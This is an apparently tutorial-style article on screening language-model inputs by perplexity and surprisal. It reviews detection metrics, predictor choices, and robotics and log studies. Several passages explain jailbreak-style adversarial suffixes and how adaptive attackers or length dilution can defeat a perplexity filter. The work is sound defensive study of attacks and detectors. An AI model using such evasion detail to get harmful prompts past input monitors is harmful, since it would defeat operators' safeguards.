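# Detecting unusual inputs to language models by prediction error

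## How prediction error measures whether an input is unusual

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence of words. It predicts text similar to its training data better than text unlike it. A detector can therefore look for unusual inputs by measuring how badly the model predicts each one and flagging those with large errors. Machine-learning researchers treat this method as one branch of out-of-distribution detection, which aims to identify inputs unlike those a system learned from. The same measurement can screen prompts sent to a chatbot, because some attacks consist of text that no ordinary user would type.

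The target model is the language model that the detector protects, and the predictor is the model whose errors the detector measures. The same model can serve as both, but a small, old predictor can also screen the inputs of a large, new target model. Much of the published evidence comes from GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

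### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it takes all the tokens so far and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities, all of them positive and together summing to 1. When the model writes, software picks the next token from this distribution. Detection involves no writing. The text already exists, so the software looks up the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came, moves one position along and does the same again. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

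$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it.

A product of several hundred small numbers is awkward to work with, so one takes logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it:

$$s_t=-\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A token that the predictor gave probability 1 has surprisal 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat, but papers that use base-2 logarithms report bits instead; one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the idea of surprisal to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory.

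Surprisals add up along a text, and *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) points out that perplexities do not. So the usual route is to average the surprisals first and take the exponential at the end. The result is the perplexity of the text:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{\bar{s}}$$

Suppose the predictor gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 1.61, 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. The sum is 9.21, the mean is 2.30, and the perplexity is $e^{2.30}$, or 10. The same result can be found without logarithms, since the inverse probabilities are 5, 2, 10 and 100, their product is 10,000, and the fourth root of that is 10. The last token accounts for half of the total surprisal. In a text of 400 tokens it would barely change the mean, which is why some detectors use windowed perplexity, the highest perplexity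 over any short stretch of the text.

A perplexity of 10 means that the predictor did as well as if it had chosen evenly among ten tokens at every step. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), perplexity is 1 if the predictor gives every token in the text probability 1, and infinite if it gives them probability 0. A predictor that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would score 50,000 on any text.

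Perplexity is much lower for real text. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69 for a set of human-written reference texts. In the same experiment, Mistral-7B, a larger language model, rewrote machine-written text to make it sound human, and its output scored 9.03. GPT-2 predicted this output with less error than the human-written texts, even though the output was untypical of human writing, so unusual text can have low perplexity.

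Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) notes that a larger vocabulary raises perplexity because the model has more tokens to divide its probability among. A rule such as "flag anything above 100" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the model.

Entropy is the last of the basic quantities. Surprisal depends on the token that came; entropy is the surprisal one should expect before seeing it, going by the predictor's own distribution over the vocabulary $V$:

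$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The earlier token, with probability 0.01 and surprisal 4.61 nats, has the same effect on perplexity whether or not the predictor was uncertain. If the predictor had spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens, as it roughly might where a surname is due, the entropy is also 4.61 nats, and the error is exactly as large as expected. If it had instead put 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, and the error is more than 25 times as large as expected.

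### Form counts for more than meaning

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three short sentences: 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad", and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd", which contains a typing error. These correspond to mean surprisals of 4.92, 5.47 and 6.95 nats per token. Reversing the sentence's meaning therefore raises mean surprisal by about half a nat, while doubling one letter, which leaves the meaning unchanged, raises it by about two. The paper presents these examples as a warning against using perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice that someone has altered a text.

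These three sentences are only one example, chosen to make a point, and they are so short that a single odd word dominates the average. Even the harmless first sentence scores nearly six times as high as the human reference texts above. But longer passages scored by a larger model show something similar. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of several machine-written continuations under the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2-13B. A continuation made up of repetitions has one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed one in which "carrot" modifies "sound" has the highest.

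The carrot example is grammatical but odd in meaning, and its perplexity still went up, so the predictor is at least somewhat sensitive to meaning. Perplexity measures whether words usually follow the ones before them. Nonsense often has high perplexity, but so do typing errors and rare names, while empty repetition has low perplexity.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A detector gives each input a single number, called a score, and flags every input that scores above a threshold. Here a higher score means a more unusual input. Perplexity is the simplest example of such a score.

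Suppose that five normal inputs have perplexities of 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40, and five unusual ones have 20, 45, 60, 90 and 400. All ten numbers are invented. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unusual inputs and sooner or later flags normal ones too:

| Threshold | Unusual inputs caught | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
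| 19 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The false positive rate is the right-hand column as a share of all ordinary inputs, which is 20% at a threshold of 30. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unusual inputs. There are only five unusual inputs here, so catching 95% of them means catching all five. That requires a threshold below 20, which gives an FPR95 of 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unusual inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random unusual input scores above a random normal one. Five unusual and five normal inputs make 25 pairs, and the unusual input scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. In the other two pairs, an unusual input scoring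 20 is compared with normal inputs scoring 25 and 40. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts a tie as half a pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would stay at 0.92 if the 400 were 4,000, or if every perplexity were replaced by the corresponding mean surprisal. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) gave articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. They used the perplexity of the model's summaries, not of the articles themselves, to distinguish these articles from BBC ones, and got an AUROC of 0.424.

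The same ten scores give an AUROC of 0.92, which looks respectable, and a false positive rate of 40%, which few operators would accept. The false positive rate is this high because one unusual input has an ordinary score of 20. That input lowers AUROC only slightly because AUROC mostly averages out its effect. Neither figure accounts for how rare unusual inputs are in practice, which matters a good deal when choosing a threshold.

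Papers also differ in what they count as a false positive, which matters when comparing their results. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the convention above, in which a false positive is a normal input that raises an alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) instead sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and reports the share of unusual inputs that also pass. On the ten scores above, this gives 20% rather than 40%.

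*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also follows the opposite convention. One test uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the model's uncertainty about its answer as the score, the paper reports a rate above 0.95 on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from a different source. This means that over 95% of the unfamiliar pairs passed as normal, not that the detector flagged over 95% of the normal ones.

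### Another source, a bad answer, or an attack

People use such detectors to flag three kinds of text. Some want to flag text from another source. Others want to flag text that the target model handles badly, so that a person can take over or the system can decline to answer. Others want to flag text written to attack the target model, for instance by making it do what its operator forbids. They cannot tell from a high score which kind they have found, and an input can be any one of these without being the others.

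An input is in-distribution if it comes from the source that the detector treats as normal, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another source. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides out-of-distribution inputs into two types. In a background shift, the style, domain or genre changes but the task's categories stay the same, as when a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the meaning changes, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Other papers use different terms. Li and colleagues use "covariate shift" for changes that preserve the label. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) uses "out-of-distribution detection" only for semantic shift and calls the detection of covariate shift "anomaly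 detection".

Experiments by Arora, Huang and He show that prediction error can identify inputs from a new source without predicting whether a model will get them wrong. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and trained GPT-2 on the same reviews to serve as the predictor. They then tested both on Yelp reviews of businesses. The perplexity score separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews. Flagging a review as coming from Yelp would therefore have been useless as a warning of error. The classifier also got 6.2% of the film reviews wrong, although they came from the normal source and had not been tampered with.

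In another pairing, a classifier trained on SNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on RTE, a collection of sentence pairs from other sources. The AUROC for telling the two collections apart was 0.946, close to the AUROC for the pairing in which accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Nobody could have predicted from the AUROCs alone which classifier would gain 0.6 points and which would lose 22.6.

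Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two separate problems. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect inputs the model gets wrong, which they call "out-of-model-scope" inputs, because very good results on unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. That seems right if the concern is wrong answers, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that the inputs have changed, whether or not accuracy has dropped yet.

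Prediction error is an indirect measure even for someone who cares only about which source an input came from. A predictor estimates $p(x)$, how probable an input is under the normal source. Li and colleagues stress that this is not enough to identify the source, because one also needs to know how probable the input is under the other source. In their example, the inputs are numbers. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unusual inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal inputs has a large error on anything far from 0 in either direction, so it flags −2 as readily as 2. But the normal source produces values around −2 about 400 times as often as the unusual source does. A deliberately bad model, centred far to the left, detects unusual inputs better because its error rises steadily from left to right. Working the example through gives an AUROC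 of about 0.86 for the perfect model and 0.92 for the bad one. Text has no left and right, but how improbable a text is under the normal source is still a different question from which source produced it.

An input can be an attack even if its wording is ordinary and the target model handles it well. For example, someone may ask a chatbot in plain, correct English for help with something it should refuse, and the chatbot may refuse. Perplexity gives little sign of such an attack. The case for using perplexity against attacks rests mainly on adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a request to make the target model comply. The basic search looks only for strings that work on the target model, whether or not they read as language, so the result often looks like gibberish and has very high perplexity. An adaptive adversary, who designs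 inputs knowing about the detector, has a reason to search for suffixes with lower perplexity.

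## Choosing the model that makes the predictions

A prediction-error score depends on the predictor as much as on the input. This is easiest to see in robotics, where a model forecasts a sensor reading and the error is the distance between the forecast and the real reading. An engineer can also create an anomaly, for instance by changing the gravity in a simulator, and so knows exactly when the alarm should start. Text has no equally simple measure of error, and no equally simple way to create an anomaly with a known starting point.

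### Forecasting a machine's next readings

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, worked with simulated machines whose controllers had learned by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error for a reward. They ran each controller under normal conditions and recorded 10,000 runs. On these they trained a dynamics model, which predicts the next set of sensor readings from the earlier ones. To forecast several steps ahead, the software feeds each forecast back into the model as if it were a real reading and predicts again. When the real reading arrives, the score is its average distance from the forecasts:

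$$A_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert o_t-\hat{o}_t^{(i)}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $o_t$ is the set of readings at time $t$, and $\hat{o}_t^{(i)}$ is one of $N$ forecasts of it made $\Delta$ steps earlier. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over all sensors. The main set-up used 40 sampled forecasts, eight from each of five separately trained networks.

A forecast made $\Delta$ steps ahead can't be checked until those steps have passed, so Danesh and Fern accept a delay of at least $\Delta$ steps between the start of a fault and the alarm. A forecast made before the fault could in principle expose a sudden fault immediately, but in their tests the delays still grew by about $\Delta$. A long horizon makes slow changes easier to detect. If a sensor drifts a little at each step, a one-step forecast starts from readings that have already drifted, so the next reading looks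 about right. With $\Delta=1$, drift was much harder to detect than the other sensor faults. Longer horizons helped a good deal with drift but made detection worse for a sensor that suddenly went dead. Averaged over all faults, horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps performed about equally well.

Surprisal is also a one-step error, because the predictor is always given the real text up to the current token. It therefore probably has the same weakness with text that gradually moves away from normal.

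The tests covered seven simulated environments, with between 4 and 28 readings per step. Three were classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and four were walking or running robots. One of eight faults began at a random point in each test run. Four affected the sensors: added noise, a dead sensor, a wrong calibration and slow drift. The other four changed the physics: wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered parts such as a weaker engine. Danesh and Fern left out faults that would have knocked the machine over at once, because those are easy to detect.

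Their best predictor was a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier readings) that outputs a range of possible next values. Using one-step forecasts, it distinguished time steps before a sensor fault from those after it, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in six environments and 0.74 in the seventh. Changes in the physics were harder to detect, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.87. Removing the memory lowered the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 in one environment and from 0.87 to 0.80 in another, and using five networks instead of one raised the average in all seven.

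The alarms were less impressive than the AUROCs. The detector raised an alarm about 3 to 7 steps after the fault on average, but it also raised one on 7% to 17% of normal time steps. Danesh and Fern consider this rate too high for practical use and want it lower by orders of magnitude. The false alarms also make the short delays hard to interpret. If they fell at random on one step in ten, a detector that ignored the fault would still raise an alarm within about ten steps on average.

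### One step ahead, and what counts as an error

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, forecast only the next state, because learned dynamics models are accurate over short spans and much worse over long ones. Their predictor takes the current state and the controller's action as input to five networks, each of which outputs a bell curve for every reading. It draws 200 possible outcomes from each network and measures how far each one lies from what happened. Using the smallest of these 1,000 errors as the score worked best, so a single good forecast was enough for a transition to pass as normal.

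Haider and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, disturbing the masses, actions or forces at a random moment. The AUROCs for severe disturbances were 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.90. For minor disturbances, which changed masses and actions by about 1%, they fell to between 0.47 and 0.58, roughly chance. Haider and colleagues consider it tolerable to miss the minor disturbances, which also hardly changed the controllers' rewards. That is reasonable if an operator cares about performance, but not if the operator wants early notice that something has changed.

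Several of the rival methods scored well below 0.5 on the minor disturbances because they measure how rare a state is in the normal data. A robot starts each run with a short movement from its initial position to a stable one, and then stays there. The starting movement is rare, so these methods gave it higher scores than the disturbed period that came later. The dynamics model's error was only slightly higher at the start, because it depends on how well the model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, even if both states are rare. Surprisal has some of this advantage, because a rare word can be easy to predict from the words before it.

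Haider and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't require the outcome, the variance among the forecasts. It did worse everywhere, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.74. They suspect that the five networks often make similar, confident and wrong forecasts in unfamiliar states, so disagreement stays low where it should be high.

The two papers' results do not fully agree. In three environments, Haider and colleagues got a higher average AUROC on the sensor faults from the earlier benchmark than Danesh and Fern had reported, and in four they got a lower one. But they could not reproduce the earlier results, and the Danesh and Fern predictor scored only 0.42 to 0.67 on the severe disturbances that Haider and colleagues introduced. The near-perfect figures for sensor faults therefore warrant some caution.

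Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, use a predictor that some reinforcement-learning methods already train, so they don't need a separate one. This predictor, called a world model, lets the controller practise on forecasts instead of in the real environment, and engineers usually discard it after training. Domberg and Schildbach kept it running, had it forecast 16 steps ahead and averaged the error over those steps. When they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly and then returned to its earlier level.

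The results are error curves for individual runs, not detection or false alarm rates. In one run, a simulated arm picked up a ball, carried it to a target and held it there. The error was about 0.4 while the arm held the ball, and tripling the elbow's gear ratio to imitate a defect raised it to about 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was working normally. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would have raised a false alarm during the pick-up, which is one reason to compare each error with the error expected at that point. Noise in the average error hid other changes, although some individual sensors showed them clearly.

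### Does a better predictor make a better detector?

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that a separate prediction network could help detect deliberate attacks on programs that play five Atari video games from the screen image. The attacker alters the pixels slightly so that the program chooses a wrong move. The prediction network, trained on a million frames per game, predicts the current frame from earlier frames and moves. The detector gives the playing program both the real and predicted frames, and flags the real one if the program's probabilities over moves differ too much between them. The score therefore measures how much the prediction error changes those probabilities rather than how much the pixels differ.

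Lin and colleagues saved the frame predictor for the game Pong at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 steps, and used each version in the detector. More accurate versions detected attacks better. The test covered only one game and one predictor, and the attacker knew the playing program's parameters but did not know about the detector. The method also relies on the frame predictor being different from the playing program, since Lin and colleagues expect an alteration designed to fool the playing program to have little effect on the predictor.

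The result may not carry over to text. A Pong frame has more or less one correct continuation, so a better predictor makes smaller errors on normal frames, which makes attacks easier to detect. Even a perfect predictor makes errors on ordinary text, because a sentence can continue correctly in many ways. Li and colleagues constructed a bell-curve example in which a perfect model of the normal inputs detected unusual ones less well than a deliberately bad model. Lower perplexity on normal text is therefore a reasonable thing to look for in a predictor, but only a test on unusual text can show whether the predictor detects it.

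### Logs, where the readings become tokens

Machine logs fall between sensor readings and prose. Like prose, they are sequences of discrete symbols, but they are machine-generated and highly repetitive.

The small control units in a car constantly exchange messages, and a late or missing message can signal a fault. Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie (2025), in *Good Enough to Learn*, trained a language model from scratch on about 8 billion tokens of this traffic. The model had 400 million parameters but a vocabulary of only 408 tokens, and it read time values digit by digit. They tried two scores, perplexity and a top-k rule that flags a token if it is not among the $k$ tokens the model ranked highest.

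These rules can disagree because rank ignores how confident the predictor was. In the earlier entropy example, one token had a probability of 0.97 and three others had 0.01 each. Any of those three passes a top-5 rule despite its high surprisal. If the predictor spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, 95 of them fail the rule, although all 100 are equally surprising. In the car logs, the top-k rule found fewer of the labelled anomalies than perplexity did, and Bogdan and colleagues chose perplexity.

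Using perplexity, Bogdan and colleagues' detector flagged 60% of the lines labelled as anomalous, and 90% of the lines it flagged had that label. When an alarm anywhere in a run of anomalous lines counted as correct, both figures were 81%. A second round of training had used known anomalies to make the model less certain about them, so these results do not come from prediction error alone. The labels came from a rule-based system that Bogdan and colleagues describe as unreliable, so some apparent false alarms may have been real faults.

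They give no false positive rate, and calculating one from these figures requires knowing how common anomalies were. The line-level results would imply a rate of about 0.07% if 1% of lines were anomalous, and about 1.7% if 20% were.

Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, used perplexity to look for intruders in security logs. They used a public dataset of ten simulated attacks, with about 3.2 million log entries, 5.7% of which belonged to the attacks. As the predictor, they took Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model, and trained it further on normal entries only. A second model compressed the preceding entries into a few vectors and placed them before the current entry, so the entry's perplexity depended on what had just happened on the machine. They then smoothed the scores over time because attack entries tend to come in bursts.

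The new detector's average AUROC over the ten sets was 0.929, against 0.684 for an earlier detector called AIRTAG on the same lightly processed logs. Both averages are too high. On one set, the new detector ranked normal entries above attacks, which gave an AUROC of 0.254, but Otsu and colleagues reported one minus that, 0.746. An operator would need to know already which entries were attacks to make that switch. Using 0.254 lowers the average to 0.880. The same correction on two sets lowers AIRTAG's average to 0.638, so the new detector still scores higher.

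Otsu and colleagues attribute the failure to a large volume of normal entries that occurred only in that set. The predictor had not been trained on such entries and predicted them less accurately than the attack. Any detector trained only on normal inputs can fail this way when normal inputs change.

AUROC is also a poor guide to an analyst's workload on data of this size. A false positive rate of 1% would mean about 30,000 false alarms across the ten sets.

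Their other comparisons bear directly on the choice of a predictor:

| What they varied | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No earlier entries as context | 0.866 |
| One earlier entry | 0.886 |
| Five earlier entries | 0.872 |
| Nine earlier entries | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as predictor | 0.900 |
| Llama 3.2 1B as predictor | 0.899 |
| Gemma 3 1B as predictor | 0.887 |
| Scores without smoothing | 0.889 |
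| Scores with smoothing | 0.929 |

A little context helped more than a lot of context did. The two larger predictors did no better than the smallest. Otsu and colleagues suggest that training for dialogue may have made the larger ones less suited to scoring logs, but they did not test this, and the differences are small. Smoothing helped more than any change of predictor in the table.

Further training on normal logs also improved an ordinary language model that lacked the added context, although the version trained for 200,000 steps did worse than the one trained for 150,000.

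Otsu and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier evaluation of AIRTAG. Its language model was trained on a mixture of normal and malicious entries, and the malicious entries in all ten sets shared a few telltale strings. The released training files even had the correct label at the end of each line. The same problem can arise with any predictor, because one trained on an attack will predict that attack well and give it a low score.

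### Four predictors for text

The four main options for screening prompts are the target model itself, a small public model such as GPT-2, a table of how often short word sequences occur, and a model trained only on the deployment's own inputs. None of the experiments above compares all four on prompts, so the arguments for each are based largely on how it works.

| Predictor | Cost per prompt | Access to token probabilities | When the score's scale changes | What an adversary can obtain |
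|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Small, if the operator runs it anyway | Full for the operator; often none for a customer of someone else's model | With every new target model | The exact score, if the target's weights are public |
| GPT-2 or similar | One pass through a small model | Full | Never, unless the operator replaces it | The exact score |
| Word-sequence counts | Table lookups | Full | With every recount | The exact score, if the counts come from public text |
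| Model trained on the deployment's inputs | One pass, plus training | Full | With every retraining | An approximation, unless the model leaks |

The target model has to read the prompt anyway. To score the prompt as well, it must compute and keep the probabilities at every position, which text-generation software normally skips. A separate predictor needs its own pass, and the arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The smallest GPT-2 therefore does about one-seventieth as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-parameter target. It can also reject a prompt before the target starts, but it reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so longer prompts must be split.

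A company that builds on another company's model through an online interface may receive only the reply, not the probabilities needed to measure prediction error, and would then have to use a different model for the predictions. Chat models also have a disadvantage as predictors, because their final stage of training usually teaches them to produce good answers rather than to predict what users type.

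**Counting word sequences.** The oldest kind of language model is a table. It estimates the probability of a word from how often that word followed the previous one or two in some collection of text:

$$p(w_t\mid w_{t-2},w_{t-1})=\frac{\text{count}(w_{t-2}\,w_{t-1}\,w_t)}{\text{count}(w_{t-2}\,w_{t-1})}$$

Suppose "reset my" occurs 200 times in a company's support requests, followed by "password" 150 times and never by "router". The table gives "password" a probability of 0.75 and "router" a probability of 0, which makes the surprisal of "router" infinite. A single new but harmless phrase would then trigger the alarm. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the probability from the table and the word's overall frequency. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and "router" makes up one word in a thousand, its probability becomes 0.0001 and its surprisal 9.21 nats, while the surprisal of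 "password" is about 0.39 nats.

Such a table takes little compute and is easy to inspect. It predicts each word from only the two or three words before it, so it cannot capture that a name introduced in the first sentence is likely to return in the fifth. This hardly matters for gibberish, because the neighbouring words already fail to fit together. A table of counts has no gradients, so attacks that use gradients to find the small changes that would most alter a model's output don't work on it, though an adversary can still try strings one after another.

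**Training on the deployment's own inputs.** This is the only option that bases what counts as normal on inputs from the operator's users. Arora, Huang and He did something similar when they trained GPT-2 further on film reviews before using it to detect business reviews. Otsu and colleagues got better results by training on normal logs, which also supports this approach. Training a model from scratch takes far more text than most operators have, though Bogdan and colleagues could use 8 billion tokens because cars produce messages continuously. For most operators, fine-tuning a small public model on the deployment's inputs is more realistic.

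Training the predictor on users' past inputs requires the operator to store what users type. If those records already contain attacks, the predictor learns them as normal. And when the operator launches a new product, questions from its customers will look unusual until someone retrains the predictor.

**Comparing scores across tokenisers.** A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it depends on how the text is cut. Suppose one model cuts a 400-character text into 100 tokens with a mean surprisal of 3.0 nats, and another cuts it into 80 tokens with a mean of 3.5. The first looks better because its perplexity is 20 and the second's is 33. But the second gave the whole text a higher probability, since its total surprisal is 280 nats and the first's is 300. Total surprisal divided by the number of characters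 can be compared across tokenisers. Here it is 0.75 nats for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

On the car logs, for example, Bogdan and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.32 with a tokeniser that turns each line into one token and 1.04 with one that uses about 50 tokens per line. Per line, the second is worse, because its perplexity is 1.04 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 7. The comparison is rough, because a whole-line tokeniser treats unseen lines as unknown tokens, and the context lengths may also have differed.

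Measuring prediction error per character makes two predictors comparable, but a threshold set for one does not carry over to the other, because each makes its errors on different texts. The operator therefore has to set the threshold again whenever the predictor changes. This favours a fixed predictor separate from the target model, since the operator may replace the target several times a year.

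**Secrecy.** If the predictor is public, an adversary can compute the score of any input before sending it. If it is trained privately, the adversary can't compute the exact score. The protection this gives depends on how closely a public model's scores would match the private one's, and two models trained on English will agree about most English text. If the target is its own predictor, anyone who has its weights can compute scores without a second model. GPT-2 has a small advantage because its training text dates from 2019 or earlier, so it cannot contain attack strings published after that.

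A small, fixed public model looks like a sensible first choice for catching gibberish, and a table of counts may be enough. For detecting inputs from another source, the evidence favours a model adjusted to the deployment's own inputs, because a general model has no information about which source is normal.

### What is normal for a model trained on the web?

For a dynamics model, the recorded runs define what is normal. For a language model trained on much of the web, what is normal includes recipes, source code, court rulings, chat logs, spam and typing errors in many languages. Suppose a cookery site uses such a model to screen questions to its chatbot, and someone sends a page of ordinary Python code. The code is out-of-distribution for the site, but the model was trained on a lot of Python and may give the code a lower perplexity than a hastily typed question about soup.

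A short calculation shows how little exposure this takes. Treat the training text as a mixture of sources, where source $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ and produces text $x$ with probability $p_k(x)$. An ideal predictor of the mixture gives $x$ the weighted sum of these probabilities, which cannot be smaller than any one of its terms:

$$p(x)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)\;\ge\;w_j\,p_j(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln p(x)\;\le\;-\ln p_j(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w_j}$$

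The total surprisal exceeds that of a specialist in source $j$ by at most $\ln(1/w_j)$, however long the text is. If the source makes up one-millionth of the training text, the difference is at most 13.8 nats. Over 400 tokens, that is at most 0.035 nats per token, far less than the two nats that one doubled letter added in the film example. Real models do worse than this ideal on rare sources, but the calculation explains why a broad predictor's surprisal may barely change when the source does.

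An operator also cannot define normal as "whatever was in the training data". Developers often do not publish that data, and a model can handle an input badly even if its training data contained similar ones. For example, the training data of most language models almost certainly contains many typing errors, yet such errors still make models less accurate. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a public language model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors.

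Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch so that they could control its training data and give "out-of-distribution" a clear meaning. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that they expect to contain practically no typing errors because GPT-4 wrote them. They then added errors to a chosen share of the words, at most one per word, by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals. None of these errors changes the length of a word.

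The model also read single characters instead of word pieces, so typing errors could not change how the text was split. With an ordinary tokeniser, a typing error can break one familiar token into several short ones, and a high score might then reflect the different split as much as the error itself.

Suresh and colleagues scored inputs using a sparse autoencoder rather than prediction error. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first one's internal activity from a small number of features. They scored an input by how badly the rebuilding went and how unusual the active features were. The small model's mean score was 527.9 on stories without errors and 568.7 on stories with errors in half the words. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 771.8 without errors and 858.9 with errors in 80% of the words. The two models' scores are on different scales, but the scores of clean and altered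 stories overlapped more for Llama. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data contained many typing errors, which fits the mixture calculation.

This result doesn't show how well surprisal would separate the same stories. With errors in 20% of the words, the correlation between their score and an entropy score was below 0.09 in absolute value, so the two scores picked out largely different inputs. Typing errors are foreign to the TinyStories model, but a public chatbot receives them every day, and a detector that flagged them all would mostly flag ordinary users. An operator still has to collect real inputs and measure their scores to decide what is normal.

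## Combining token errors into one score

The predictor gives an error for every token, but an alarm needs one number for the whole input. The way the detector combines the errors heavily affects which inputs it catches. An average works well for text from another source, which is often slightly odd throughout, but it can hide an adversarial suffix, which is a short stretch of very odd tokens after an ordinary request.

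### What each rule misses

Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and the tokens of a suffix have 9 each. If a 20-token suffix follows 80 ordinary tokens, the mean is 4.2 nats and the perplexity is 67, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens alone. If the same suffix follows 500 ordinary tokens, the mean is 3.23 nats and the perplexity is only 25, so screening by whole-text perplexity would probably miss the second prompt. A window that covers only the suffix gives a perplexity of about 8,100 in both cases.

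The table applies six rules to these two prompts and to a harmless text of 520 tokens, in which one rare name has a surprisal of 12 nats and all the other tokens have 3. All values are in nats.

| Rule | 80 ordinary tokens, then the suffix | 500 ordinary tokens, then the suffix | Harmless text with one rare name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 420 | 1,680 | 1,569 |
| Mean | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 12 |
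| Highest mean in a 20-token window | 9 | 9 | 3.45 |
| Mean of the highest 5% | 9 | 7.62 | 3.35 |
| Highest running total above 3 nats | 120 | 120 | 9 |

The sum is useful for comparing predictors on one text but poor for comparing texts, because every extra token raises it. Here the harmless text scores nearly four times as high as the shorter attack. Taking the mean removes this effect but causes the dilution described above.

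The maximum avoids dilution, but it ranks the rare name above both attacks. It also tends to rise with text length. If one ordinary token in 1,000 has a surprisal above 10 nats, and such tokens occur independently, the chance that a text contains at least one is 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000.

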